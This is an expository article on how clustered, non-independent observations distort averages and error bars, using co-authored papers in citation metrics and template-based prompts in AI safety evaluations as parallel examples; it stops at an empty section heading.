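# Correlated observations in citation counts and in AI safety evaluations

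## What it means for observations to depend on each other

Most formulas for the uncertainty of an average assume that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the next. Citation data and the test results of AI models both often break that assumption because a single source appears in the data several times.

Suppose a scientific paper has five authors and ten citations. Databases list it in every author's record, and under the common practice of *full counting*, each author gets full credit for the paper and all its citations. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) shows that the five authors then have 50 citations between them, though only ten exist. In a safety test for a language model, an evaluator might write a prompt template, such as a request for help with a dangerous task that leaves the setting blank, and fill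 the blank in ten ways. This gives ten prompts and ten outcomes. But if the model refuses one prompt, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the later outcomes add less information than the first.

Is this the same statistical problem, and do the same corrections work?

Both situations are common. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. NLM's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation* counts 150.4 million author entries across 34.2 million records with named authors. Papers from before 1975 averaged 1.89 authors and those from 2020 to 2023 averaged 6.38. One paper has 5,154. (NLM capped the number of names it recorded between 1983 and 2000, so the averages for those years are too low.) In *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science*, Khan and Tozal (2025) found that author lists were growing in every discipline they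 examined.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that safety benchmarks draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, gives an unusually open account of this in its own suite. The suite's 11,167 cases consist of 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 variants that apply fixed attack techniques to them.

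The five author entries are copies of a single measurement, but the ten prompts give ten measurements, because the model answers each prompt separately and can give different answers.

### Which average

A *cluster* is a group of observations that share a source, and an *item* is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. Repetition within clusters can shift the average, because sources with more entries count for more. It can also make the error bar around the average too small, and either problem can occur without the other.

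Duplication alone does not shift an average. Suppose a field consists of two papers, one with five authors and ten citations and one with a single author and two citations. The average over papers is 6. The average over author entries is (5 × 10 + 2) / 6, about 8.7, because the better-cited paper appears five times. If both papers had six citations, the two averages would agree exactly, whatever the number of authors. In general,

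average over entries − average over clusters = Cov(m, y) / (mean of m),

where m is the number of entries in a cluster, y is the cluster's own average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when large clusters tend to have high scores. With no such tendency the gap is zero.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue that counting a paper once per co-author favours scientific fields in which co-authorship is common and is associated with extra citations. Medical statisticians encounter the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, and call it informative cluster size.

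The *item-weighted mean* counts every item equally, while the *cluster-weighted mean* counts every cluster equally, however many items it has. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how far apart the two can be, using a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 patients, in which the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 patients, in which it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over patients and 3 over clusters. Both figures are correct, since 1.4 is the benefit to the average patient and 3 is the benefit in the average cluster.

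People who evaluate text classifiers face this choice under other names. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) distinguishes macro-averaging, which gives each category of text equal weight, from micro-averaging, which gives each text equal weight, so large categories dominate the average.

The choice depends on the *target quantity* (statisticians say "estimand"), which is the number an analyst sets out to estimate and states before choosing any method. For a hospital programme that aims to reduce deaths, Kahan and colleagues would average over patients, since that gives the effect on the population. For a trial that aims to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, with each doctor's patients as a cluster, they think the average over doctors may also matter, because the trial is about doctors' habits.

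For a safety test, the item-weighted mean is a sensible target if the number of prompts per template roughly matches how often people make that kind of request. If the number only reflects how many variants were easy to generate, the item-weighted failure rate depends partly on the evaluator's script, and a cluster-weighted mean is easier to defend. The cluster-weighted mean still depends on how the evaluator defines templates, because each template gets equal weight and splitting one into two changes the average.

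This happens with whole benchmarks too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a common scale using each one's average score. The paper acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

### From correlation to an error bar

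If every cluster has the same number of items, the item-weighted and cluster-weighted means are equal, but the error bar can still be badly wrong.

Take n items, each with variance σ². If they are independent, the variance of their mean is σ²/n, and the square root of that is the *naive standard error*. If they are not, the variance of their sum also includes a covariance for every pair. Say that two items from the same cluster have correlation ρ and two items from different clusters have correlation zero. A cluster of m items contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), so its sum has variance

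mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's mean, (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on the limits of comparing AI models by human preference, uses this formula for judgments that belong to one cluster. With k clusters that are independent of each other, the variance of the overall mean is smaller again by a factor of k. Since n = km,

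variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It multiplies the variance, so the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

The correlation ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike observations in the same cluster are. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and in that range it equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes both ends of the range using patients and clinics. If patients' characteristics are unrelated to their clinic, the effective sample size is close to the number of patients.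 If all the patients in a clinic were identical, measuring more than one of them would add no information, and the effective sample size would be the number of clinics.

Author entries are at that second extreme. All five entries for a paper carry the same citation count, so ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of papers. PubMed has 4.39 author entries per record, so a naive standard error computed over entries would be too small by a factor of more than two. Distinct papers from the same institution can also depend on each other, though less strongly. *Mapping the impact of papers on various status groups* (2021) treats papers as nested within institutions, because papers from one institution resemble each other in their chance of reaching the most-cited 10%. That resemblance lowers the effective sample size and raises the standard errors.

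For AI test items, ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template and at 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository. By the formula, 100 items in groups of ten would be worth about 13 independent items at the higher value and 75 at the lower one. Even a small ρ can shrink the effective sample substantially when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that 25 prompts per family with a ρ of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

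*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, combines a high correlation with large clusters. Its questions come from symbolic rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models ρ averaged 0.896, so the design effect was about 40 and the thousands of questions had the precision of roughly 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% margin of error rose from 1.2 points to 7.5. The benchmark could not rank three leading models that had finished within a point of each other.

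When clusters differ in size, as they usually do, the formula needs Σm²/Σm in place of m. This is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen item belongs to. It is larger than the plain average because large clusters contain more of the items, so using the plain average overstates the effective sample size. The suite in *Thomson* has 11,167 cases, with an average of 2.9 per family. If ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to about 5,700 independent cases if all families were the same size, and fewer if family sizes varied.

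### One hundred items from ten templates

For example, suppose an evaluation has 100 items, made by filling each of 10 templates in 10 ways. The model succeeds on half of the items, and ρ is 0.5.

A ρ of 0.5 is less extreme than it may sound. With a 50% success rate, two items from the same template have the same outcome three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for two unrelated items. A model would show this pattern if it succeeded about 85% of the time on half of the templates and about 15% on the rest.

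The variance of a single pass-or-fail item is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the naive standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Its square root is about 2.35, so the corrected standard error is about 11.7 points. The effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18.

A conventional 95% interval therefore runs from about 27% to 73%, while the naive calculation gives 40% to 60%. With only ten clusters, even the wider interval is a little too narrow. In Anglin's simulations of texts grouped by writer, formulas gave accurate intervals only with an adjustment to the degrees of freedom, which allows for the small number of clusters, as well as to the sample size.

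The same formula shows what other designs would have achieved at the same success rate and the same ρ:

| Templates × items per template | Total items | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 3 | 33 | 8.7 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18 | 11.7 |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 | 11.2 |

Going from 100 items to 1,000 on the same ten templates reduces the standard error by half a point. No matter how many items each template supplies, k templates cannot give more precision than k/ρ independent items, which here is 20. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes the same limit in medicine. When the number of clusters is fixed, precision levels off as the clusters grow, so some trials cannot reach their intended power by recruiting more patients per cluster.

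The effective sample size of a single cluster cannexceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between observations in the cluster. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a planning formula based on this limit, in which matching n₀ independent judgments takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) correlated ones. At a ρ of 0.05, matching 10 independent judgments takes 19 correlated ones, and no number of judgments from that cluster will match 20.

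The example's ρ of 0.5 is also within the range that researchers have measured for repeated ratings of the same answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each answer ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The ten items from one template in the example are worth 1.8.

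The right standard error depends on the target quantity. If the aim is to learn how the model handles requests of this general kind, 11.7 points is appropriate, because it accounts for the fact that another evaluator would have written ten other templates, some easier and some harder. If the target is success on only these ten templates, differences between templates do not count as error. Only the variation within templates remains, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the naive 5 points is wrong for either target.

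There are three kinds of correction available. Reweighting changes how much each observation counts, and so changes the average itself. Fractional counting, for example, splits one credit per paper among the co-authors. Widening the error bar leaves the average unchanged but replaces the naive standard error with a larger one, using the design effect or a clustered standard error, which allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated. Modelling the clusters means fitting a hierarchical model, with separate variation between clusters and within them. This usually changes both the weights and the error bar, and Kahan and colleagues warn that when cluster size is informative, the estimate can miss both the item-weighted and the cluster-weighted mean.

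## Counting co-authored papers for countries, universities and authors

Citation analysts can correct for repeated papers by changing how much each copy counts. Full counting gives a paper with N authors a total weight of N. *Fractional counting* gives each co-author 1/N, so every paper has a total weight of one. Both methods also work for universities and countries, with N as the number listed on the paper.

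*Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) applies full and fractional counting to maps of who works with whom. Full counting gives a researcher's decision to write a paper with 500 colleagues 100 times the weight of a decision to write one with five, while fractional counting gives both decisions the same weight.

### Two countries, both above average

Waltman and van Eck show what full counting does to averages with a world of four papers and two countries. The papers are all in one field and have 20 citations between them, an average of five. Dividing each paper's citations by five gives a normalised score, on which the average paper scores 1. (In real data the divisor is the average for papers from the same field and year, which is meant to make scores comparable across fields.)

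| Paper | Countries | Citations | Normalised score (c) | Number of countries (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | A and B | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |

A country's score is the mean of its papers' normalised scores. Under full counting, paper 4 is a whole paper for each country:

A: (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.27

B: (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.10

So both countries are above the world average, and there are no other countries. Under fractional counting, paper 4 is half a paper for each:

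A: (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 2.5 = 1.12

B: (0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 1.5 = 0.80

Now A is above average and B is below. If each country's score is weighted by its number of papers, the fractional scores always average exactly 1, because each paper counts once in total. The full-counting scores average 1.20 in this example. Waltman and van Eck call the difference of 0.20 the *full counting bonus*.

For n papers, where paper i has score cᵢ and mᵢ countries, their formula is

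full counting bonus = Σmᵢcᵢ / Σmᵢ − Σcᵢ / n.

The first term is the average over country entries and the second is the average over papers. It is the same gap as the one between an item-weighted and a cluster-weighted mean, with each paper as a cluster. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the first term by n, which gives the mean of mc over the mean of m. Subtracting the mean of c leaves

[mean of mc − (mean of m)(mean of c)] / (mean of m) = Cov(m, c) / (mean of m).

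In the example, m has a mean of 1.25, c has a mean of 1, and mc has a mean of (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 4.0) / 4 = 1.5. The covariance is 1.5 − (1.25 × 1) = 0.25, and dividing it by the mean of m gives 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The two methods therefore give different world averages only if heavily co-authored papers get more or fewer citations than others. (The same covariance can shift the average success rate over a set of adversarial prompts.)

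The bonus from full counting depends on the field, so readers can't correct for it by comparing every country with 1.20 instead of 1. Waltman and van Eck show this with a second example. In field X, countries A and B write one paper each and one together, and all three papers have ten citations. In field Y, countries C and D also write one paper each and one together, but the separate papers have four citations each and the joint paper has seven. Under fractional counting, all four countries score exactly 1. Under full counting, A and B still score 1, while C and D score 1.10.

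C and D have identical records and are the only countries in field Y, so they can't both be better than average in it. They look better than A and B only because joint papers do well in that field. Waltman and van Eck distinguish *weak field normalisation*, in which the papers in each field average 1, from *strong field normalisation*, in which the countries active in each field average 1. Full counting satisfies the weak condition but can fail the strong one, which is needed to compare countries across fields.

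### How large the bonus is

Waltman and van Eck measured the bonus on articles and reviews from 2009 and 2010 in the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, counting about four years of citations. As a percentage of the average score, it was:

| Field | Countries | Organisations | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | 10.8% | 19.3% | 35.2% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 16.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
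| Life and earth sciences | 12.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 5.6% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 6.9% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| All fields | 12.6% | 21.1% | 24.8% |

The bonus is largest for authors, even though citations rise less steeply with the number of authors on a paper than with the number of countries, and hardly rise at all between two and five authors. The bonus depends on a covariance, which reflects both how steeply citations rise with m and how much m varies. Author numbers vary far more than country numbers, which more than makes up for the weaker relationship.

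The bonus was even larger for another common measure, the share of papers among the most-cited 10% of their field and year. It was 30.4% for authors, 26.5% for organisations and 17.1% for countries.

The bonus varies much more between narrow fields than between broad ones. For organisations, it was 148% in general and internal medicine and 176% in nuclear physics, but close to zero in organic chemistry. A university that scores 2.50 in general medicine and 1.00 in organic chemistry under full counting is therefore roughly average in both, although it looks far stronger in medicine. The average organisation scores about 2.48 in general medicine and about 1.00 in organic chemistry.

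Comparisons over time have the same problem. The share of papers with authors from more than one country rose from 4.6% in 1981 to 21.5% in 2010, and the bonus for countries grew too. Waltman and van Eck calculate that a country whose full-counting score rose from 1.02 in 1981 to 1.14 in 2010 would have been about average in both years.

Switching methods affects some countries much more than others. Among the 25 countries with the most papers, fractional counting reduced the number of publications by 9% for Turkey, 16% for the United States, 32% for England, and 42% for both Switzerland and Scotland. (The database treats Scotland and England as separate countries, so a paper by authors in Edinburgh and London counts as an international collaboration.) All 25 citation scores fell as well. Iran's fell by only 0.03, while those of Belgium, Denmark, Scotland, Sweden and Switzerland fell by 0.21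 to 0.25. The United States' score fell from 1.34 to 1.30, but it rose from eighth place to fourth because several countries above it lost more.

Waltman and van Eck found direct evidence that the effect on universities depends on subject mix. They compared the two methods on 500 universities, using the share of each university's papers that are among the most-cited 10%. Fractional counting lowered this share by almost 2 percentage points on average and by more than 4 points for some universities. The 100 universities with the largest proportion of biomedical papers lost almost 1.5 points more than the 100 with the smallest, as expected from the high bonus in biomedicine.

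For all of these comparisons, an analyst must decide how to split a paper. If nine authors work at one university and the tenth works at another, the analyst can give each university half, or give the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. Waltman and van Eck prefer to split by authors or by the addresses on the paper, since the university with nine authors probably did more of the work. The choice doesn't affect the size of the bonus, because every version gives the paper a total weight of one. It also made little difference to the 25 countries. Each country's citation scores were within 0.04 of each other across four ways of splitting papers and two methods that give the whole paper to its first or corresponding author.

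### Arguments for full counting

Most bibliometric analyses used full counting when Waltman and van Eck wrote, and they discuss four arguments for it.

One objection to fractional counting is that co-authors rarely contribute equally, so splitting credit equally is arbitrary. Waltman and van Eck reply that full counting also gives all co-authors the same credit. They add that an equal split gives a country or university too much credit for some papers and too little for others, and these errors should roughly cancel over many papers.

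*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) provides much better data than was previously available on how unequal contributions are. It analysed 46,910 statements in which applicants to two Canadian funding programmes estimated their own percentage of the work on each of their papers. The applicants tended to overestimate their share. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%, together more than 100%. Even so, first authors claimed far more than the rest, and last authors on papers with longer author lists claimed somewhat more than those just before them.

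Donner and Vincent-Lamarre then compared seven ways of splitting one credit with the percentages claimed on co-authored papers. The equal split had the lowest rank correlation, 0.40, while the best three methods reached about 0.75. The equal split was off by 32.5 percentage points on average, compared with 20.2 for geometric counting, which halves the credit at each step down the author list. They did not test full counting, but it couldn't have had a higher correlation than the equal split, since it gives every author of every paper the same credit.

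Errors from splitting credit equally among co-authors are serious for individuals but probably minor for countries. A doctoral student who is first author on most of her papers gets too little credit for nearly all of them, so the errors in her total add up. A country has first, middle and last authors, so errors in its total can cancel. First-author counting and the equal split nearly agree for countries, which suggests that most of the errors do cancel.

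Waltman and van Eck disagree with another criticism of fractional counting, that it discourages collaboration. They regard it as neutral and full counting as an unfair advantage for collaborators, because full counting can raise researchers' counts with no change in their work. If two researchers who each write one paper a year alone begin adding each other's names to their papers, full counting credits each with two papers a year, while fractional counting still credits each with one. Vavryčuk (2018), in *Fair ranking of researchers and research teams*, adds that a productive collaboration will lead to more papers and citations, so its members benefit even after dividing the credit.

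If a university or funder wants to reward collaboration, Waltman and van Eck suggest that it measure collaboration separately. In Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), for example, citation impact makes up 15% of a university's overall score, and international co-authorship, measured separately, makes up another 2.5%.

Fractional counting is also harder to explain. A researcher may think that her joint papers matter as much as her solo ones, and she may not like to see "3.7 papers" on her record. Waltman and van Eck partly accept this, but they point out that full counting also produces strange results, such as every country being above average.

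The last argument is that full counting measures participation while fractional counting measures contribution, so each is valid for its own purpose. Waltman and van Eck agree, but think people seldom want to know about participation when they compare fields. Much of the dispute is therefore about which quantity to measure. Switzerland's full-counting score of 1.57 shows how papers with a Swiss author perform on average. Comparing that score with 1 doesn't show whether Switzerland beats the average country, because the average under full counting is about 1.13.

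Waltman and van Eck consider fractional counting essential for countries and universities, but they see reasonable arguments for and against it for individual researchers and small groups. Their argument for fractional counting depends on field normalisation, and they doubt that normalised scores are accurate enough for the small number of papers that a researcher or small group has.

### Where the method changes findings about authors

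For individual authors, the counting method can reverse a result. In *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, Fanelli and Larivière (2016) tested the common complaint that pressure to publish has made scientists write more and more papers. They studied the first 15 years of the careers of 41,427 researchers whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. The number of papers per researcher had risen in recent decades, but the number of co-authors had risen faster, and the increase in papers disappeared after they adjusted for co-authorship. In most disciplines, adjusted output had been flat or falling even since 1980.

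Their adjustment was rough because they divided each researcher's total number of papers by the average number of co-authors, which gives a lower figure than adding up 1/N for each paper if team sizes vary. The adjustment could also mislead if technicians and statisticians who once went without credit are now listed as authors, because a longer author list would not then mean that each author did less. But Fanelli and Larivière also did a separate count of first-author papers, which avoids both problems, and again found no overall increase. Researchers who started in 1998 had about two fewer first-author papers than those who started in 1950. Chemistry and earth science were exceptions, with rapid growth after 1980. So scientists put their names on more papers than they used to, but there is little sign that each of them produces more.

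The effect is more complicated for the *h-index*, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Universities often use it in hiring and promotion. Vavryčuk imagines three researchers who each have 20 papers, 300 citations and an h-index of 10. One always works alone, one always has four co-authors, and one always has nine. With fractional counting, their h-indices are 10, 3 and 1.7.

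Those numbers depend on whether one divides the papers or their citations. Vavryčuk's calculation divides the papers, so a paper with five authors adds only a fifth to the count. The other fractional method divides each paper's citations by its number of authors and then finds h in the usual way, which gives 10, 4 and 3 for the same three records. The h-index is a threshold, not an average, so there is no single natural way to add weights to it, and the covariance formula doesn't apply.

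Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested the version that divides citations, which they call h-frac. They took 1,000 of the most-cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and collected their scientific awards, from Nobel Prizes to fellowships of learned societies. They compared the ranking by citation measure with the ranking by number of awards using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

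In physics, the correlation (τ) between the h-index and recognition fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Citation records were still related to recognition, but authorship had changed. Large physics collaborations list all their members on every paper, and the average number of co-authors per paper for these physicists rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Across all four fields and two databases, the average τ for the h-index fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, while the average for h-frac rose from 0.28 to 0.32.

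The h-index also declined among researchers who averaged no more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant collaborations don't fully explain the decline. H-frac didn't simply favour people who work alone, since the ten physicists with the highest h-frac included Albert-László Barabási, whose papers had 5.6 authors on average.

Awards are an imperfect standard, though. They usually go to individuals, so a measure that gives little credit for work in a large consortium will tend to match them, even if the prizes undervalue that work. Koltun and Hafner also selected their researchers by total citations under full counting, so their sample included many consortium members who might not have qualified otherwise. They repeated the test with the less-cited half of each field and with different sets of awards, and h-frac still correlated better with awards. Full counting seems to have made the h-index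 a worse guide to who wins awards. It is harder to say whether h-frac is a better guide to who did the best science, and a τ of 0.32 is modest in any case.

Some findings hold under both full and fractional counting. *Quantity and/or Quality?* looked at whether the researchers who publish most also write the most highly cited papers. The most productive 6.3% of authors had 53% of the papers in the top 1% by citations under full counting, and 46.8% under fractional counting. The correlations between output and highly cited papers were also about 0.1 to 0.2 lower under fractional counting, but the pattern was the same.

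### Between full and fractional counting

Full and fractional counting are the two ends of a continuous range. In 2019 Sivertsen, Rousseau and Zhang proposed *modified fractional counting*, which gives each author of an N-author paper a credit of

1 / N^(1/k), where k is at least 1.

With k = 1 this is ordinary fractional counting. As k grows, N^(1/k) approaches 1 and the method approaches full counting. The aim is a balance between fields with different publication habits. The credit of one author is:

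| k | 2 authors | 5 authors | 10 authors | 100 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractional) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| k → ∞ (full) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Egghe and Rousseau, in *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025), prove that the credit is a weighted geometric average of the fractional credit, with weight 1/k, and the full credit, with weight 1 − 1/k. For k = 2 the weights are equal, and the credit is 1/√N.

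For any k above 1, the credits for a co-authored paper add up to more than one. The total is N^(1 − 1/k), so with k = 2 a paper with 100 authors has a total weight of 10. Applying the method to citation averages would therefore shrink the full counting bonus but not remove it. In the example with two countries, k = 2 gives each country a credit of 0.71 for paper 4. Country A then scores 1.19 and country B scores 0.95. The weighted average is 1.09, so the bonus is 0.09, a little under half of the original 0.20.

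A university's credit for a paper depends on whether its authors are counted separately or together. Suppose two of a paper's five authors work at the same university, and k = 2. Adding up the two authors' credits gives 2/√5, or 0.89. Sivertsen and colleagues instead raised the university's share of the authors to the power 1/k, which gives √(2/5), or 0.63. Paul Donner pointed out this discrepancy in 2024. Egghe and Rousseau show that the two rules reward different behaviour. Under Sivertsen and colleagues' rule, a university with three authors on one five-author paper gets 0.77, while a university with one author on each of three five-author papers gets 1.34. Adding up author credits gives 1.34 in both cases. The rule based on shares therefore favours collaboration with outsiders over collaboration among colleagues.

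An analyst can also keep full credit for everyone and change the standard of comparison instead. Waltman and van Eck describe this as *multiplicative counting*. A paper by two countries counts fully for both, but it also counts twice in the field's average. In the four-paper example, the average becomes (3 + 6 + 1 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 6 citations instead of 5. Country A then scores 1.06 and country B scores 0.92, and their weighted average is 1 again. The drawback is that a paper with many countries has more influence on the average to which all papers are compared.

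*Multiplicative versus fractional counting methods for co-authored publications (2015)* compared multiplicative with fractional counting on 3.6 million articles and 500 universities. The differences in citation scores were generally small but large enough to reorder the universities considerably. Both methods give a world average of 1, so analysts who agree that the bonus should be removed can still end up with different rankings.

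### What rankings and researchers use now

Major rankings publish both kinds of count, often with fractional counting as the main one. The Leiden Ranking of universities comes from CWTS, the research centre at Leiden University where Waltman and van Eck developed their argument. CWTS's *Indicators*, which describes the methods for the 2025 Open Edition, calls fractional counting the preferred method for citation impact because it allows fairer comparisons between fields. A university with two of a paper's five authors gets credit for 2/5 of the paper. Users can switch to full counting, and the ranking always uses full counting for collaboration and open access, where the natural aim is to measure participation. CWTS (2026) has announced that the ranking will stop using Web of Science data and rely on open data. The 2026 Open Edition already covers more than 3,000 universities.

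The Nature Index, which tracks research articles in selected journals, has a fractional measure called Share and a full one called Count. According to *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), Share is the index's "signature metric" and depends on the proportion of an article's authors who belong to an institution or country. Count gives an institution one point for each article with at least one author from that institution.

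Research papers are less consistent. According to Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, full counting and equal fractional counting are still the standard methods in bibliometrics, despite the evidence that neither matches what authors say they contributed. They also cite a 2008 survey of 85 conference papers that counted publications, of which only 31% stated their counting method and 6% gave a reason for it. That survey is old, but the omission matters because the choice of method can change a result, as it did in the productivity study.

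### Weights do not fix error bars

Fractional counting corrects the average but not the naive standard error. If every paper has five authors, each author entry has a weight of 1 under full counting and 0.2 under fractional counting. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither the average nor its standard error, so the naive standard error over author entries is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, under either method.

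Shared papers also make the scores of different countries correlated. In the two-country example, a few extra citations to paper 4 would raise the average citations of both A and B. Fractional counting reduces the paper's weight in each average, but the paper is still in both, so the errors in the two averages remain correlated.

Researchers have to deal with this separately. Fanelli and Larivière chose a sample in which no two researchers shared a paper, and gave this as their reason for treating the errors as independent. CWTS publishes a "stability interval" beside each university's score. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the set of papers at random and recalculating the score. In its example, a university with 15.3% of its papers in the most-cited 10% has an interval from 14.1% to 16.5%.

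## Significance tests on citation records

Publication and citation records often serve as evidence that two groups of researchers differ. The usual significance tests treat each researcher as an independent observation, even though co-authors' records overlap.

*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) divided 1,372 climate researchers into those who accepted the evidence for human-caused warming and those who did not. The classification used signed public statements and the author list of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the publication figures came from Google Scholar. The convinced researchers averaged 119 publications and the unconvinced 60. A Mann–Whitney test gave a P-value below 10⁻¹⁴.

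To run a Mann–Whitney test, an analyst ranks all the researchers by number of publications and calculates how often a member of one group outranks a member of the other. The P-value is the probability of a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed if group membership had nothing to do with publication counts. The standard formula assumes that the researchers' publication counts are independent of one another.

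Joint papers break the assumption that researchers' citation records are independent. If two convinced researchers run a laboratory together and put both names on everything, a productive year raises both their counts, and the test treats it as two independent observations. When records within a group rise and fall together, the group's average varies more than the formula allows, so the P-value is too small. Papers with authors from both groups have the opposite effect, because they move the two averages in the same direction and make the difference between them less variable.

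Counting publications separately for each researcher is full counting. In a reply to critics, Anderegg and colleagues defended how they defined the groups and rejected the suggestion that journals had suppressed sceptical papers, but did not discuss co-authorship. One of their checks is indirectly relevant, because the IPCC report's 619 contributors are an obvious group to check for shared papers. The results were similar when the convinced group included only people who had signed a statement.

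### Whether joint papers could explain the gap

A P-value of 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to a difference of about 7.7 standard errors, and the usual 5% threshold is 1.96. To bring the difference down to that threshold, joint papers would have to make the true standard error almost four times the naive one, a design effect of about 15.5. If all the researchers worked in separate teams of 30, this would require a correlation of 0.5 between publication counts within each team.

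A more extreme case would be a field made up entirely of teams of ten whose members have identical publication lists. The design effect would be 10, and the difference would still be about 2.4 standard errors, for a P-value of about 0.015. This calculation is approximate because the Mann–Whitney test uses ranks. Dependence between co-authors therefore could not plausibly overturn the result, although it does mean that the figure of 10⁻¹⁴ should not be taken literally.

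Co-authorship is a bigger problem for the averages. The averages of 119 and 60 use full counting, which credits each co-author with a whole paper. If convinced researchers tend to work in larger teams, this gives them more papers for the same amount of work. If their papers typically had twice as many authors, fractional counting would remove most of the twofold gap, and no correction to the standard error would reveal this.

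### Counting each paper once per group

An analyst can remove some of the duplication by counting each paper once for a whole group. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent "contrarians", who dispute mainstream findings on climate change, with 386 highly cited climate scientists. Only 224 of the contrarians had a paper in the study's database of climate research, so the researchers compared the publications of those 224 with those of the 224 most-cited scientists. They counted a paper once even if several members of the same group wrote it.

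The scientists had 12,665 papers with 992,206 citations, and the contrarians had 3,367 papers with 130,833 citations. That is about 57 papers per scientist and 15 per contrarian. A paper written by several members of a group counts only once, which lowers the total for a group whose members often write together. Collaboration among the scientists therefore can't exaggerate their lead, though collaboration with people outside the group still could.

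The same study's data on media coverage show how much duplication can matter. The average contrarian appeared in 104 articles and the average scientist in 57.5, so contrarians led by 81% in coverage per person. But one article can mention several people from the same group. When Petersen and colleagues counted each article once per group, contrarians led by 49% in number of articles, with 26,072 to the scientists' 17,530. The lead was smaller because each article about contrarians mentioned 1.5 of them on average, while each article about scientists mentioned 1.3.

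Petersen and colleagues also used bootstrapping and found that chance could not explain the gap in papers and citations. However, they had chosen the scientists for their high citation counts, so a large gap was inevitable. A significance test of the citation gap alone therefore adds little, however well it accounts for joint papers. In their *Addendum* (2020), they agree that it would be "tautological" to show that the scientists had more authority in science. Their aim was to compare each group's standing in science with its visibility in the media.

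### Ten authors who share ten papers

Suppose ten authors write ten papers together, with all ten names on every paper. The papers average 10 citations each, with a standard deviation of 20. (Citation counts are usually this uneven, because a few papers get most of the citations.)

The authors' citation records contain 100 entries in total. A naive standard error for the average citation count is 20/√100 = 2. But the entries contain only ten different measurements, each repeated ten times, so the standard error should be 20/√10, or about 6.3.

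The ten authors' records supply even less information about productivity. Each author has ten papers, so a test like the one on climate researchers would use ten observations, all with the value 10, and the naive standard error would be zero. But the counts are identical only because the authors are one team, so the ten records amount to one observation of how much researchers of this kind publish.

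### When clusters overlap

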